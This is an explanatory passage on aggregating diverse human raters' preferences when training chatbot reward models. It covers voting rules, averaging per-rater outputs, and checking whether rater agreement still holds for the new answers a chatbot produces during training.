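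Adding a rater requires only a few new weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate these weights. When a user asks a question, the chatbot generates several answers, a "jury" of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The choice of voting rule can change which answer wins. In the example with three answers, the Borda count picks B, while instant-runoff voting picks A because 60% rank it first. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, and chatbots often generate near-copies. The developer has to defend the choice of rule, but users can at least see it and object to it.

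Freedman tested the approach only on simulated raters, whose values were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basic functions may not capture the tastes of people unlike the original raters, and weights from ten comparisons will be rough. Rankings also discard how strongly each person prefers one answer to another.

Modeling each rater separately doesn't preserve minority views if the developer then averages the outputs. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a hate-speech model with a separate output for each of 106 raters, then averaged the outputs. Accuracy on contested posts fell from 58% to 55%. They acknowledge that averaging may have removed minority views that the separate outputs had captured.

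### Agreement on new answers

Raters may agree about every answer in the training data and still disagree about the answers the trained chatbot produces. Suppose half the panel likes replies of about 200 words and the other half likes about 600. The developer shows them pairs of replies between 50 and 150 words long. Everyone chooses the longer reply every time, so r_WG is 1, and the reward model learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the chatbot towards longer replies. When the panel has to choose between replies of 300 and 500 words, half the raters prefer the shorter one and half prefer the longer one.

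Much of the theory deals with a fixed set of answers, which makes this problem hard to see. Gölz and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of how preferences carry over from one prompt to another.

Fang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that performance on existing answers can be misleading. Three kinds of reward model did about equally well at picking the best of several answers from an unchanged chatbot. When the researchers used them to train the chatbot, two of the three soon led to worse answers. Another AI model judged the quality, so the experiment shows that reward models can fail on new answers, but it doesn't show whether people would disagree about those answers.

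*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a safeguard for training. Two AI judges score each new answer, and if their scores are too far apart, the answer gets the average reward of the other answers in its batch, so it has no effect on what the chatbot learns. This removes unreliable scores, but two AI judges can give similar scores to an answer that people disagree about.

A more direct check is to pause training, collect some of the chatbot's latest answers, and ask several people from the group to rate each one. If r_WG has fallen, the developer can no longer describe the reward as a shared preference for the answers the chatbot now gives. Similarly, each comparison in Brodkey and colleagues' method includes one answer the chatbot is currently likely to give. This keeps the data relevant as the chatbot changes, but each user makes only one comparison, so the developer would still need extra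 ratings to find out whether people agree.
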